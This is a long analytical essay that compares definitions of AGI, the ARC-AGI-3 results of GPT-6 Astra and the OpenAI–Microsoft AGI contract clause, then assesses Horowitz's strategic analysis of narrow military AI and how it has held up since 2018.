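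ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as a system that could learn any skill people can learn, as efficiently as they do. ARC Prize is the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests. A machine that already performed every job, but needed a million examples to learn a new one, would largely satisfy an economic definition of AGI but fall well short of this one.

The puzzles have changed as machines have improved. During 2024 the best score on the first version's private test set rose from 33% to 55.5%. The second version required more complex combinations of rules, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% with limited computing resources. The third version, from March 2026, replaced static puzzles with turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal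 and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and uses their results to judge how many actions a machine needs compared with a person.

ARC Prize's stated purpose is to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI, though to a sceptic, releasing a new version after every success looks like changing the standard. Given that purpose, the test is useful mainly for showing that a system falls short. A system that fails games ordinary people can solve lacks something that people have, while one that passes has closed that particular gap but may still lack something the games didn't test.

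### Leaving the decision to a contract

OpenAI and Microsoft needed a definition of AGI for commercial reasons. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces their arrangement from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft. Under the clause, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once AGI existed, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to conclude that AGI had arrived and Microsoft a reason to deny it.

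According to documents that the news site The Information reported in 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Because the test was the ability to generate that money, somebody would still have had to judge whether a system could earn that much before the profits came in. In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI it made, and that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel did so. The announcement gave no criteria for the panel to apply.

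That arrangement lasted six months. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI's payments, which are capped, continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred that the AGI clause had been removed, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same.

Amazon's deal with OpenAI may contain a similar clause. Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes, in *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI*, reported during the negotiations that part of Amazon's money might depend on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI. But the filing on the final deal redacts the milestone that would release the remaining $35 billion, so GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* treats an AGI trigger as speculation.

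A contract clause that defines AGI can settle who owes money to whom, but a declaration of AGI under that clause is weak evidence about what a machine can do. If a company ever makes such a declaration, an analyst should find out what the company gains from it before treating it as a technical finding.

### GPT-6 Astra against each definition

By the time OpenAI released Astra, its contract with Microsoft no longer depended on AGI, so Brockman's remark did not change what OpenAI owed Microsoft. Judging Astra by the other definitions requires evidence about the model itself, and most of the available evidence comes from OpenAI.

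The results most relevant to the Charter's definition are those on work tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. AGI Society lists other results from OpenAI, including 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These results show a capable and improving office assistant. They do not show that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, because the tests do not sample the whole economy and the scores do not compare Astra with people who do these tasks for a living. The public evidence does not show that the Charter's definition has been met, but nobody has run a test that could show it has not.

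The same benchmarks cannot be turned into a score on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Astra's most impressive result is the 97.6% that OpenAI reports on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, but it cannot earn Astra more mathematics points than GPT-5, which already had all ten. To approach 100%, Astra would have to gain points where GPT-5 was weak, above all in long-term memory storage. A grader could test that by telling Astra something one day and asking about it the next.

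On the DeepMind grid, Astra is presumably at least Emerging AGI, since ChatGPT was in 2023. Its mathematics score suggests a very high level of narrow performance, but whether it counts as Competent AGI depends on how it compares with skilled adults across most tasks, which the published results do not show. ARC Prize did compare Astra with people, but it recruited them from the general public, without regard to puzzle-solving experience, and tested them only on games.

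ARC-AGI-3 provides the best independent evidence, but the result is hard to interpret because Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can keep from one move to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories so that it could reuse earlier work.

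OpenAI had already argued that the Standard harness understated its models' abilities. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. With the two settings enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six. The argument has some merit, because human players aren't made to forget everything between moves except what is on a notepad. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to cope under the Standard conditions, which also allow fair comparisons between companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* shows how mixing results from different harnesses can mislead. Many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%,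 still an enormous improvement.

So the 99.9% figure is probably better for judging what Astra can do with the support its maker designed for it, and the 62.7% figure for comparing it with other models. The gap between them also shows how much the result depended on memory, which had held GPT-5 back on the psychometric scale.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest effort setting used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient than machines in this respect, but it acknowledged that Astra had passed human parity on this measure. However, the 99.9% run cost about $18,800, enough to pay for nearly 1,500 human attempts at the roughly $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses, that ARC Prize paid its players.

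ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the foundation had warned when it launched them that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The other tests don't seem to provide enough evidence either.

### The argument after Astra

Later models have not brought agreement. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a newsletter post by the business professor Ethan Mollick, describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as "almost" AGI. Mollick defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. From one prompt, the model turned a small USB keyboard into a games console by reading the code that controls it. Asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and went through public agendas from 201 local governments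 to produce the first issues of a sales newsletter. Mollick still found that it fell well behind people on important parts of many tasks. He also concedes that his definition excludes most jobs, because using a computer is only one of the many tasks they involve. A model that fully met his definition could therefore still fall short of the Charter's.

In November 2026 the argument moved on to superintelligence. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. Inc. Russia reports that the proof passed the main independent technical checks, although the institute offering a $1 million prize had not yet recognised it. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun answered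 that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

Musk cited the best thing AI had done, while LeCun cited something ordinary that it could not do. Both can be right about a jagged system. Even a remarkable proof is an achievement in one domain, and superintelligence in the usual sense requires far more. LeCun's example counts against AGI under ARC Prize's definition because it concerns how quickly a machine picks up a human skill. It counts less under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which deliberately omits physical abilities.

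Shane Legg, who proposed the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel and helped write *Levels of AGI*, evidently thinks AGI is still to come. Inc. Russia reports that he raised his estimate of the chance that it arrives by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

### "Super Intelligence" as an official term

The United States government adopted the word "superintelligence" for AI in general while researchers were arguing over its threshold. President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which reprints the order, presents the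 change as an attempt to improve the public's increasingly negative view of the technology.

The order's opening section justifies the new name by the capabilities of the most advanced systems, but its definition is far wider. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order as defining "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The statute covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that people set. Deep Blue, which chose chess moves in pursuit of a goal its makers gave it, would appear to qualify, as would a program that predicts when a lorry needs new brakes.

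The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the one-word term familiar with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, using it to mean AI that far surpasses people in virtually every domain. Deep Blue surpassed people only at chess, and the brake program may not surpass them at anything. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, an explainer for the military news site Defense One, noted that the president was rebranding AI with an existing term of art. The Marine Corps article treated superintelligence and AGI as the same thing, which blurred two hypothetical kinds of machine. The order goes further by applying the name of a hypothetical machine to software that agencies have used for decades.

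The official meaning may change again. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The adviser must also assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the statutory definition of AI. Agencies do not have to alter existing regulations, contracts or historical documents, so a contract can call a logistics program "AI" while next year's report calls the same program "Super Intelligence". A foreign analyst who counted mentions of "Super Intelligence" in American defence documents would see a surge in late 2026, even if the armed forces had installed no new systems.

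## Why do strategic analysts so often study narrow, near-term uses?

For years, much of strategists' work has left AGI and superintelligence aside and concentrated on military software that recognises images, steers drones or helps with logistics. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, defended that choice in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Texas National Security Review, 2018).

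Horowitz's spectrum runs from narrow programs like AlphaGo to a superintelligent AGI, with transformative AI in between. It has no separate category for an AGI only about as capable as a person, which would presumably count as transformative. So when Horowitz sets AGI aside, he mostly means AI that is more capable than people.

He focused on narrow AI for two reasons. First, he thought that, of the AI that existed in 2018, narrow applications were the most likely to affect armed forces over the next two decades. Second, experts disagreed about whether an AGI that could outpace people would emerge fairly soon or was hundreds of years away, which he illustrated with a survey of AI researchers.

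The claim about likelihood is a good reason to study narrow AI first. The disagreement among experts is a weaker reason to leave AGI out, because any who expected it in the short to medium term expected it within Horowitz's own two-decade timeframe. Such wide disagreement is a reason not to rely on any single date, including a very late one.

Horowitz also had a theory of how military innovations spread, and he could apply it only to fairly definite uses of a technology.

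### What an armed force has to pay for and change

According to Horowitz's adoption capacity theory, how fast a military innovation spreads and how it affects the balance of power depend on how much money and organisational change it requires. He defines a military innovation as a significant change in how an armed force organises itself and fights, with or without a new machine.

The financial side includes the cost of each unit of hardware and whether the underlying technology has commercial uses. Railways spread quickly in the 19th century because companies wanted to ship goods, so no army could gain a lasting advantage from them. Stealth technology has only military uses and is expensive and complicated, so few countries have managed to copy it. On the organisational side, Horowitz asks whether an innovation disrupts what a force regards as its main job, and whether it threatens the status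 of the people at the top, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

His favourite example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but that navy was also the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and it wanted carriers mainly to launch spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in the battleship, realised that a carrier could be a mobile airfield. Carriers remained hard to operate even after everyone understood what they were for. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

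Applied to AI, the theory gives different results for different uses.

| Use of AI | Commercial counterpart | Organisational change | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing drone video | Close: companies use similar image recognition | Small | Spreads fairly quickly, with little lasting advantage |
| Drone swarms | Partial: civilian swarms don't have to adapt to being shot at | Large: cheap machines challenge a force built around expensive aircraft | Favours whoever is willing to reorganise |
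| Managing a battle at machine speed | Few obvious ones | Large: new specialties, training and routes to promotion | Harder to copy, with a larger first-mover advantage |

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to automate the analysis of drone video, was relatively easy to adopt because it did not threaten any high-status group of officers. The US Navy passed over the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself, and funded the MQ-25, a drone that refuels other aircraft, including crewed fighters such as the F-35. Horowitz thinks bureaucratic politics helped to keep the X-47B, the more disruptive of the two drones, out of production.

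Analysts could not work out any of this for "AI" in general, which has no unit cost and does not threaten specific careers. AGI is even harder to assess, because an analyst would have to guess what it would cost to run, whether a rival could copy it, and which officers it would replace, if not all of them. Even narrow AI was an imperfect fit, because Horowitz had developed the theory for major military innovations and, by his own account, AI had not yet produced one.

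### Fast spread or slow spread

Horowitz did not know whether the AI most important to armed forces would come from companies or military research, so he considered both possibilities.

If AI comes from companies, it should spread quickly. Firms copy one another for profit, researchers publish their methods, and developers give tools away, as Google did with its TensorFlow software in 2015. Running a program also takes far less computing power than training it, so a country may be able to use one it could not have built. Horowitz suggests that companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could become leaders or close followers. First-mover advantages would then be small. If all sides had software of similar quality, states might compete by buying large fleets of cheap machines. He compares this competition to the rivalry over steel and chemicals in the late 19th century, which involved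 many countries and companies, unlike the race to the moon, which involved two governments.

Similar technology would not necessarily bring similar power. In 1940 Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft. Germany won the Battle of France because it had found a much better way to use them together.

If the important AI comes from military research, rivals have to steal it or work out its principles from what they can observe. Some parts may not be for sale, and some knowledge may be classified. The software also has to resist hacking and deception and work alongside other weapons. These obstacles would make a head start last longer and concentrate competition among powers such as the United States, China and Russia. The leader would still have reason to worry, because a military that believes it is ahead may see no need to reorganise.

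Expensive computing could also favour the leaders, even if the technology is commercial. If only a handful of firms in the world could afford to build a model for ordinary customers, its commercial origin would help it spread, but the cost of building one would keep that ability concentrated. An analyst who knew only that the technology was commercial could not tell which effect would be stronger.

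CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reaches similar conclusions. Image recognition should spread because it has obvious commercial uses, while a country could keep battle-management software from competitors for longer. But Horowitz is affiliated with CNAS, so this agreement is not independent support.

He expected states to hurry in both scenarios. If advances are hard to copy, a state will fear being shut out, and if they are easy to copy, it will have to move quickly to keep up. States cannot easily see how far their rivals have got, since an algorithm is much harder to observe than an aircraft carrier under construction.

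AGI comes up only briefly, near the end of Horowitz's 2018 article. He thought being first to develop it would be especially important only if that locked in economic or military leadership before others caught up, and he considered so large a lead unlikely. In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he again focused on narrow AI and expected limited first-mover advantages in most areas, partly because knowing that a rival's algorithm works can help others build their own. But he wrote that a general algorithm would give a first mover "a substantial advantage" if it could write other algorithms, operate in many domains and learn new things without forgetting old ones. His expectation of limited first-mover advantages therefore applies only to narrow AI, the kind he chose to study.

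### Studying what exists

Researchers can test a narrow system and find out how it fails, which they cannot do with a hypothetical one. In *Policy Roundtable*, the introduction to a set of essays on AI and international security, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues favoured research on specific applications. They worried most about brittleness, the tendency of a system to fail badly outside the conditions it was built for. In one of the essays, Missy Cummings describes an image-recognition program that mistook a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in unusual poses for things like a punching bag, a parachute or a bobsled, depending on the pose. An officer can use that finding, for example by keeping the program away from targets that might be lying on their side.

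There was much less evidence about the *military* effects of narrow AI. Cummings counted very few military systems in service that relied on it. Drones mostly flew by fixed rules. The Tomahawk cruise missile, already over 30 years old, used a primitive form of AI to match camera images with stored ones, and it could not respond if the scene changed. Cummings also warned that states could exaggerate their AI capabilities fairly easily, so outsiders might not be able to trust even the little evidence they had.

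Horowitz acknowledged in 2018 that the use of AI in war had not yet reached even the stage of the first tanks in the First World War. His account of swarms and battle management therefore relied on commercial software, early experiments and the history of other technologies. That is a respectable way to study the future, but it is still speculation, which makes the contrast between real narrow AI and imaginary AGI less sharp. Image recognition already existed, but software that could run a battle at machine speed was largely an idea, and the scenario with large first-mover advantages depends heavily on uses of that kind.

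Some evidence about general AI was also available, because states and companies were already reacting to the prospect of it. In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security in Israel*, a 2021 memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Antebi describes the present as the era of narrow AI and gives general AI a short chapter. She lists three obstacles: general AI has no agreed definition or measure, neuroscientists do not understand how people learn quickly and generalise, and the hardware is not powerful enough. But she also reports wide agreement among researchers that the promise of general AI had already created a dangerous race to build it, led by the United States and China. States that expect a large gain from being first may neglect safety.

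An analyst could study the race to build AGI without deciding whether AGI is possible. The legend of El Dorado led to real expeditions, though no one ever found the place. The lack of a working AGI is a good reason not to predict in detail what one would do in battle, but it does not justify ignoring what governments do because they expect one.

### Annual budgets and long-lived equipment

Many strategic studies are written for people who have to make decisions soon. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), for example, is written for members of the US Congress, who vote on defence spending every year. It reports that most analysts expect AI to have "at least an evolutionary—if not revolutionary—effect", while a few expect minimal impact. Legislators can respond to evolutionary effects immediately by asking whether a particular programme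 works, what it costs and who is responsible when it fails. They would find it harder to set aside money in next year's budget for a machine that might be centuries away.

CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018), a companion to its report on strategic competition, serves the same need. It sorts possible uses of AI under headings such as cybersecurity, intelligence, homeland security and diplomacy. An official responsible for one of these areas can turn to that section and find a use to try.

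This reason is convincing for decisions that officials can change quickly. If an agency buys a program to sort drone video and a better one appears in two years, it can probably replace the first without much harm. But defence ministries also make decisions that are hard to reverse. A warship ordered now may serve for decades, as may an air base, and some of the cadets who enter military academies this year will be generals in the 2050s. Armed forces also learn slowly. In Horowitz's own example, China's navy had worked on carrier operations for two decades by 2018 and was only starting to become competent at them.

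His two-decade horizon is therefore fairly long for a budget committee, but short compared with the lifespan of some of the equipment the committee pays for. Planners cannot rely on the AI assumptions of a study that ends in 2038 for a shipbuilding plan that will still be in effect in 2060, unless somebody checks whether the ship would still make sense under different assumptions.

### Theories built for particular uses

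Strategists have more theory for narrow AI than for AGI partly because they can borrow it from the history of earlier technologies. For example, Allen and Chan's 2017 Belfer Center study, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, drew lessons from nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology. It proposed three goals for American policy: preserving the country's technological lead, supporting peaceful and commercial use, and mitigating catastrophic risk.

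The historical precedent an analyst starts with greatly affects which issues they consider. Allen and Chan included nuclear weapons among their cases, whereas CNAS, which compares AI to electricity, looked to the industrial revolutions. An analyst who starts with nuclear weapons will naturally think about secrecy, catastrophe and the first country to succeed, rather than the skills, investment and widely shared benefits that electricity brings to mind.

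CNAS used its comparison to list what might make a country powerful in AI: data, skilled people, computing power, organisations able to adapt, cooperation between government and companies, and a willingness to use the technology. An analyst can compare countries on most of these only after naming a use. CNAS points out that a vast store of mobile-phone data is useless for training a program to find objects in satellite photographs. Horowitz argues similarly in his later essay that China's large population gives it a great deal of consumer data, but that the American armed forces' decades of experience fighting wars should yield better data for military planning. Which country has the data advantage therefore depends on the use.

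Drawing on economics, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that recent AI has made statistical prediction, one ingredient of decisions, much cheaper. When something becomes cheap, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap cars make roads more valuable. Cheaper prediction therefore makes good data and clear judgment more valuable. Georgia Tech, where Lindsay teaches, lists the four steps into which they divide a decision: collecting data, interpreting it (prediction), deciding what to do in light of one's goals and values (judgment), and acting.

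A hypothetical air strike shows why judgment does not disappear. Suppose a program examines a picture of a convoy and puts the probability that it is carrying enemy artillery at 90%. Otherwise, the lorries are carrying civilians. If the commander considers a mistaken strike *k* times as bad as a successful one is good, she should order the strike only when the probability *p* satisfies

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

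If *k* is 5, the threshold is about 83% and she strikes. If *k* is 20, it is about 95% and she holds back. The program's prediction is the same in both cases. A more accurate program would help her, but greater accuracy would not determine what *k* should be.

Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt that war provides good enough data or clear enough judgments for machines to simply replace people. They expect armed forces that adopt AI to become more complicated, because people must manage the data and settle the judgments. Enemies will then have a reason to attack both, for instance by corrupting the data or confusing the people in charge. This would create uncertainty and friction, and lead to fewer of the rapid robotic wars that some writers imagine.

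This theory is useful for understanding machines that predict, but how far it would apply to AGI depends on what "judgment" means. If it means skill at weighing a confusing situation, a machine as capable as an experienced officer would have it by definition, and judgment would no longer be scarce. If it means the authority to decide what a country is fighting for, a machine wouldn't gain it just by becoming more capable, because people would have to hand it over. Some might want to, since Horowitz observes that autocrats, who don't trust their own people, have a reason to let algorithms make some military decisions.

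Analysts disagree about whether existing theories could cover AGI. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects AGI to follow the path of earlier "non-kinetic" innovations, meaning those that do not work by physical force. If she is right, strategists already have a good deal to build on. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 article from Marine Corps University Press, predicts instead that an AI exceeding human abilities will arrive within about a decade and disrupt strategic thought immediately and totally. In that case, the old theories will be of little use and new ones are needed more urgently. Neither view supports leaving AGI out of strategic analysis altogether. The lack of theory does justify making only modest claims about AGI, and perhaps having analysts who best understand drones continue to study them.

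### Caution about speculation

Some analysts avoid studying AGI because they distrust the people promoting it. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, compares talk of AGI to religious prophecy about the end of the world. He notes that AI companies, defence contractors and the officials who buy weapons can benefit from exaggeration, whether they promise paradise or warn of a Chinese victory. Meanwhile, the ordinary problems of military automation get less attention. He worries about commanders who expect too much of their software, officers who can no longer write or think without it, and governments that end up in long wars because they expected AI to win them quickly.

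These are serious problems, and none of them requires AGI. But Lindsay goes further and puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. He means a single system that *exceeds* human cognitive abilities in *all* areas, which is closer to superintelligence than to AGI in the usual sense. Someone could accept his estimate and still think AGI in the usual sense is quite likely.

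He argues that computers cannot care about anything or make moral commitments in a physical and social world. This may be true, and it would be a strong reason not to let a computer decide when to go to war. But like Searle's Chinese room, the argument is little evidence of how well a machine could plan a war.

Humility is a better reason for caution than confidence that AGI will not arrive. A commentary in The Dispatch (2025) recommends humility because "no one knows whether AGI is possible" or what it would do to humanity. That position is inconsistent with Lindsay's near-certainty as well as the enthusiasts', but it still allows analysts to study what would follow if AGI were built. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, says that as a scholar of international security he is not equipped to judge how likely AGI is in the near future, so he asks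 how it would affect international security if somebody built it. He answers that the country responsible would probably gain military advantages, which could be wrong but does not depend on when AGI arrives.

Horowitz could have done the same in 2018. Conditional analysis can mislead, though, because readers tend to remember the vivid scenario and forget that it was conditional. A minister who has read many papers on AGI may come to think it more likely for that reason alone. Caution about speculation is thus a good reason to label scenarios clearly and check who funds them. It doesn't oblige analysts to study only what they are sure of, a standard that would also rule out studying most wars.

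### The unlikely cases that drop out

The main objection to the narrow focus is that it can exclude the cases with the largest consequences. Defence ministries normally consider severity as well as likelihood when choosing what to study. They plan for nuclear war, though they consider it improbable, because being unprepared would be far worse than wasting the effort. The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* applies this reasoning to AI and concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of possible developments, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

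A simple calculation shows what the objection depends on. The value of studying a possible event is roughly

*V* = *p* × *L* × *r*

where *p* is the probability of the event, *L* is the loss it would cause if nobody had prepared, and *r* is the share of that loss that the study would help to avoid. Suppose that a narrow application has a 90% chance of mattering, would cause a loss of 10 units, and is well enough understood that good analysis would avert 20% of the loss. Studying it is worth 1.8 units. Suppose also that AGI has only a 5% chance of arriving in the same period but would cause a loss of 1,000 units. If analysis could avert even 5% of that, studying AGI would be worth 2.5 units and would deserve priority. If it could avert only 1%, the value would fall to 0.5.

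These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown, but they illustrate how someone can defend the narrow focus without claiming that AGI is impossible or even very unlikely. A defender can argue that *r* is tiny because nobody knows how to study AGI well. Critics can reply that *r* is tiny partly because so few people have tried. The first few competent studies of a neglected problem may be worth far more than another study of a well-covered topic such as drone swarms.

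OpenAI chose the opposite scope for a paper on international security. The paper covers advanced systems that can plan, reason and coordinate across many subjects, and leaves out narrow applications such as image recognition and the late stages of targeting. OpenAI acknowledges that specialised models are already changing warfare, but suggests that general ones may have the greatest potential to transform security. It sells general models, so it has an obvious interest in that conclusion. It also says the boundary between the two kinds of model is blurring as general systems take over specialised functions, which would make it harder to study one and ignore the other.

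A single article has to leave something out, and Horowitz explained what he omitted and why. That sensible choice becomes a problem when a whole field makes it. If every analyst in a defence ministry studies the most likely uses of AI and assumes that a colleague is handling the rest, the ministry will have many papers on drones and none on AGI. Horowitz has helped to fill that gap as a series editor of Perry World House's 2025 collection on the AGI race.

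## How well has the narrow focus held up since 2018?

Horowitz was writing about the next two decades, so in late 2026 twelve years of that period remain. He also hedged a good deal and treated fast diffusion as one of two scenarios. But enough has happened since 2018 to check some of his expectations.

### The uses he expected

Image recognition, which Horowitz thought armed forces would find easy to adopt, has been used in combat. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that Project Maven's software had helped to find targets for more than 85 air strikes in the Middle East in one day. People checked what the software found. The Israeli armed forces said in November 2023 that they were using a system called Habsora ("the Gospel") to produce targets quickly in Gaza. Outsiders can't easily judge how accurate either system is.

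Moore also said that Central Command had tried software that recommended weapons and plans of attack, but that the software frequently fell short of human planners. This fits Horowitz's expectation that software for managing a battle would be harder to develop and adopt than software for recognising objects.

Drones have become more autonomous in Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Some drones now carry software that steers them over the last stretch to a target the pilot has chosen. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that such software raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These are rough wartime figures, but even half that improvement would matter to an army.

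In 2018 Horowitz suggested that AI could "bring quantity back into the equation" by letting cheap, networked machines threaten expensive ones. Cheap drones did become important in Ukraine, but human pilots flew most of them, so militaries were using drones in large numbers before the drones had much autonomy.

The 2018 article predicted military uses of narrow AI well. It covered the right technologies and gave a fair idea of which would arrive first.

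### The models that defence ministries bought

The same officer would have been less prepared for what ministries bought in 2025 and 2026. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to apply their most advanced models to military and administrative work. In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff general-purpose models, starting with Google's Gemini. A strategy memorandum in January 2026 set a goal of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. That month the French defence ministry announced an agreement with Mistral, a French developer of general-purpose models.

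Horowitz imagined armed forces adopting AI one use at a time, with a separate programme for each. A defence ministry with a general-purpose model can add a use without a new purchase, and perhaps without any senior officer noticing, so an analyst who counts programmes will undercount uses.

He could hardly have predicted this. OpenAI published its first GPT model in June 2018, a month after his article appeared, and few people then expected that armies would want a program that predicts text.

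The official documents show that staff have access to the models, but this is weak evidence of a gain in military power. A contract ceiling is only the most that a ministry can spend, and using Gemini to draft memos does not make an army better at fighting. Horowitz's argument that military power depends on how organisations use a technology applies just as well to general-purpose models. The narrow focus missed the kind of AI that ministries would buy, but his theory still gives a good reason for caution about what the purchases have achieved.

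### How quickly rivals catch up

The fast-diffusion scenario assumed that the important AI would come from companies, and so far most of it has. One measure of how fast it spreads is how long open models take to match the best closed ones. Anyone can download an open model, so a foreign ministry can run and modify it on its own computers.

Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed the leading models by about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. These delays are very short by military standards, given that rivals have struggled for decades to copy stealth aircraft.

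How much a short delay matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If the length of task the best models can complete doubles every *d* months, a country *L* months behind can complete tasks 2^(−*L*/*d*) times as long as the leader's. When *d* is 24, a country four months behind can complete tasks 89% as long, a difference hardly anyone would notice. When *d* is 4, the same lag reduces this to half, and a seven-month lag to about 30%. So when AI is improving fast, there can be a large gap in capabilities between countries even if advances spread quickly.

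An open model also comes without the computers needed to run it. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* described models as expensive to train but cheap to run, which is still true for a single answer. But running them can become expensive, because current models often reason at length before they answer and a ministry may want thousands of copies working at once. GPT-6 Astra's expensive run through ARC Prize's games is a small example.

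Computing power for AI is concentrated in a few places. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15%. A small country can download nearly the same model as a great power, but it can run far fewer copies. The small country also depends on developers of open models, who need a great deal of computing power themselves and could stop publishing. Measuring the lag of open models from public release dates also understates the lead of any government that can use models before their release.

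Both of Horowitz's scenarios have partly come true. The software spreads within months, as he expected of commercial technology, but the capacity to use it on a large scale stays with the countries he expected to lead if diffusion were slow. A lasting first-mover advantage probably depends more on data centres and chips than on algorithms.

### What the best-seller survey measured

To show that experts disagreed about the future of AI, Horowitz cited a survey question about best-selling books. He wrote that only 50% of AI researchers believed an AI system would be able to write one by 2049, and that about 75% thought it could take until 2090. He treated these percentages as shares of researchers, but in the original survey they are probabilities.

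Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, reported the results. They had surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016, and 27 of them considered when AI could write a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list. Each gave three points on a personal forecast, such as a 10% chance within ten years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve *F*ᵢ to each person's three points and averaged the curves:

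*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *F*ᵢ(*t*)

The averaged curve reaches 50% after 33 years, in 2049, but we can't infer from it how many researchers expected a machine to succeed by then. The average would be 50% if all 27 had put the chance at exactly 50%. It would also be 50% if 13 had been certain that a machine would succeed by 2049, 13 had been certain that it wouldn't, and one had put the chance at 50%. Horowitz's wording describes something like the second case, but the figure he cites is consistent with both.

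The 2090 date probably comes from a chart whose bars run from the year when the averaged forecast reaches 25% to the year when it reaches 75%. If so, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 75% chance that a machine would be able to write a best-seller *by* 2090. Readers of Horowitz's sentence would instead think that three-quarters of researchers expected a long wait.

His broader point about disagreement still holds, because the survey contains better evidence for it. In their combined forecasts, respondents who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave the same chance within 74 years.

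The 2049 estimate was also less precise than it looks. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports the median answers to two versions of the question. Some respondents estimated the chance of success by a given year, while others named the year when the chance would reach a given level.

| Median chance of a machine-written best-seller | By 2026 | By 2036 | By 2046 | By 2066 |
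|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents given the years | 1% | 25% | not asked | 62.5% |
| Respondents given the probabilities | 10% | not given | 50% | 90% |

Changing only the wording raised the estimated chance of success by 2066 from 62.5% to 90%. For a strategist in 2018, the more useful estimate was the 25% chance by 2036, a date within Horowitz's two decades. Someone who saw only the 2049 date could easily have concluded that the matter would not arise in that period.

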